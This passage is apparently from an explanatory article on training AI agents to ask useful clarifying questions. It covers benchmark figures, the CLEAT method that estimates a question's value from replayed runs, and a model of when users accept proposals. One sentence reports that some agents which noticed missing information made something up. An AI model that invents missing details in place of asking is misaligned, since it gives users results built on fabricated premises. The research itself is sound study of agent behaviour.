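| Agent has to ask | 41.8 |
| Agent has all the answers from the start | 78.1 |
| Original tasks, with nothing missing | 85.3 |

The 41.8 per cent figure is the only one that also requires the agent to have asked the right questions, so the comparison slightly exaggerates how hard asking is. Even so, most of the gap between 41.8 and 85.3 per cent disappears once the agent has the user's answers. Some agents didn't notice that anything was missing. Others noticed but made something up, asked questions too vague to answer, or forgot the original request once they had a reply.

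Asking more questions didn't reliably improve the results. When the agents failed a task, they had asked only 37 to 40 per cent of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. Telling agents to ask more often would therefore fix only part of the problem.

### Training an agent to ask useful questions

The value of a question also depends on what the agent does with the answer. If the household robot will cook regardless of what the user says about the guests, the question has no value, and if it misunderstands the answer, asking can do harm. The classical calculation assumes the agent makes the best possible use of what it learns. Huang and colleagues' method, CLEAT, instead measures how much a question helps the actual agent.

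From the same point in a conversation, the training program runs the agent several times after a particular question and several times without it. In the runs without it, the agent can still ask questions of its own. The difference in average score is

g = Q − V,

where Q is the average with the added question and V is the average without it. A small controller learns to predict g for each question on a list. The same runs also train the agent to use the answers. As the agent improves, a question may become more or less useful, so the program keeps collecting new comparisons. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted g if that value is above zero, and otherwise lets the agent continue.

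Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared CLEAT with other ways of prompting or training it. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, though its lead varied a lot. Here are four of those settings.

| Setting | Best alternative (%) | CLEAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Recognising requests that lack details | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| Airline customer service | 33.3 | 35.0 |
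| Telecoms customer service | 24.2 | 24.9 |

In both customer service settings, the lead is smaller than CLEAT's standard deviation over three training runs. A further experiment used information gain (how much an answer reveals about the user's goal) to decide which questions to try during training. Compared with no guidance, this improved results in four of six settings but lowered them by 3.3 points for airlines and 2.0 for telecoms. Guidance by g produced better results than information gain or no guidance in all six settings. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

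On requests with missing information, even the trained agent clarified every missing point in only 34.9 per cent of tasks, though it gave the right final answer in 48.4 per cent. The method also requires replaying the same conversation many times, which is possible with simulated users but not with real ones. CLEAT's questions come from a fixed list, so it can't ask about a priority that isn't on the list.

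### What the user can judge

None of these experiments measures how many questions a real user would tolerate. *AppWorld-UL* doesn't lower an agent's score for unnecessary questions, and CLEAT penalises a question only if the benchmark sets a penalty. Too many questions can cause failure even with a patient simulated user, as when the weaker models in *ACCORD* ran out of turns. Using explanations also takes effort. Eifler's participants spent up to half an hour on each problem and rated the problems fairly difficult, which is a lot to ask of a user who is short of time.

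ReSHAPE's agents learned more from showing plans than from asking simple questions, but only because the simulated user could judge every plan. Real users may find a large or unfamiliar proposal hard to evaluate and reject it for that reason. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by assuming that the probability of a user accepting a proposal is

1 / (1 + e^−κ(G − ρd²)).

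Here G is how much better the proposal is for the user than the current plan, d is how different it is, ρ is how difficult the user finds it to assess differences, and κ is how decisively the user responds. (Zhu and colleagues allow other functions of d, but use the square in their main experiment.)

With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that a user would accept a proposal is 0.79 if it is better by 4 at a distance of 3, but only 0.06 if it is better by 8 at a distance of 6. An agent that always proposes the best plan would therefore get a lot of rejections, and if it ignored the effort the user needs to judge a proposal, it would wrongly conclude that the user dislikes such plans.

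Zhu and colleagues built a planner that, before making its next proposal, calculates how each possible response would change its beliefs. In simulations where proposals were hard to assess, it reached the user's preferred outcome 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.5 per cent for the best method that looked only one step ahead. It had no advantage when proposals were easy to assess.

They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about how well they can judge changes. An agent that only makes proposals it expects the user to accept will therefore learn less about that user. However, the simulated users followed the formula the planner assumed and didn't lose patience after a few rejections.

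This is a reason for the household robot to offer small, concrete choices. It could ask, "Shall I vacuum instead of laying the table and sorting the post?" The user can answer in a few seconds because the swap changes only part of the plan and doesn't affect dinner. A complete new timetable for the hour might be better, but the user would have to read it, compare it with the old one and imagine the result while getting ready for guests.
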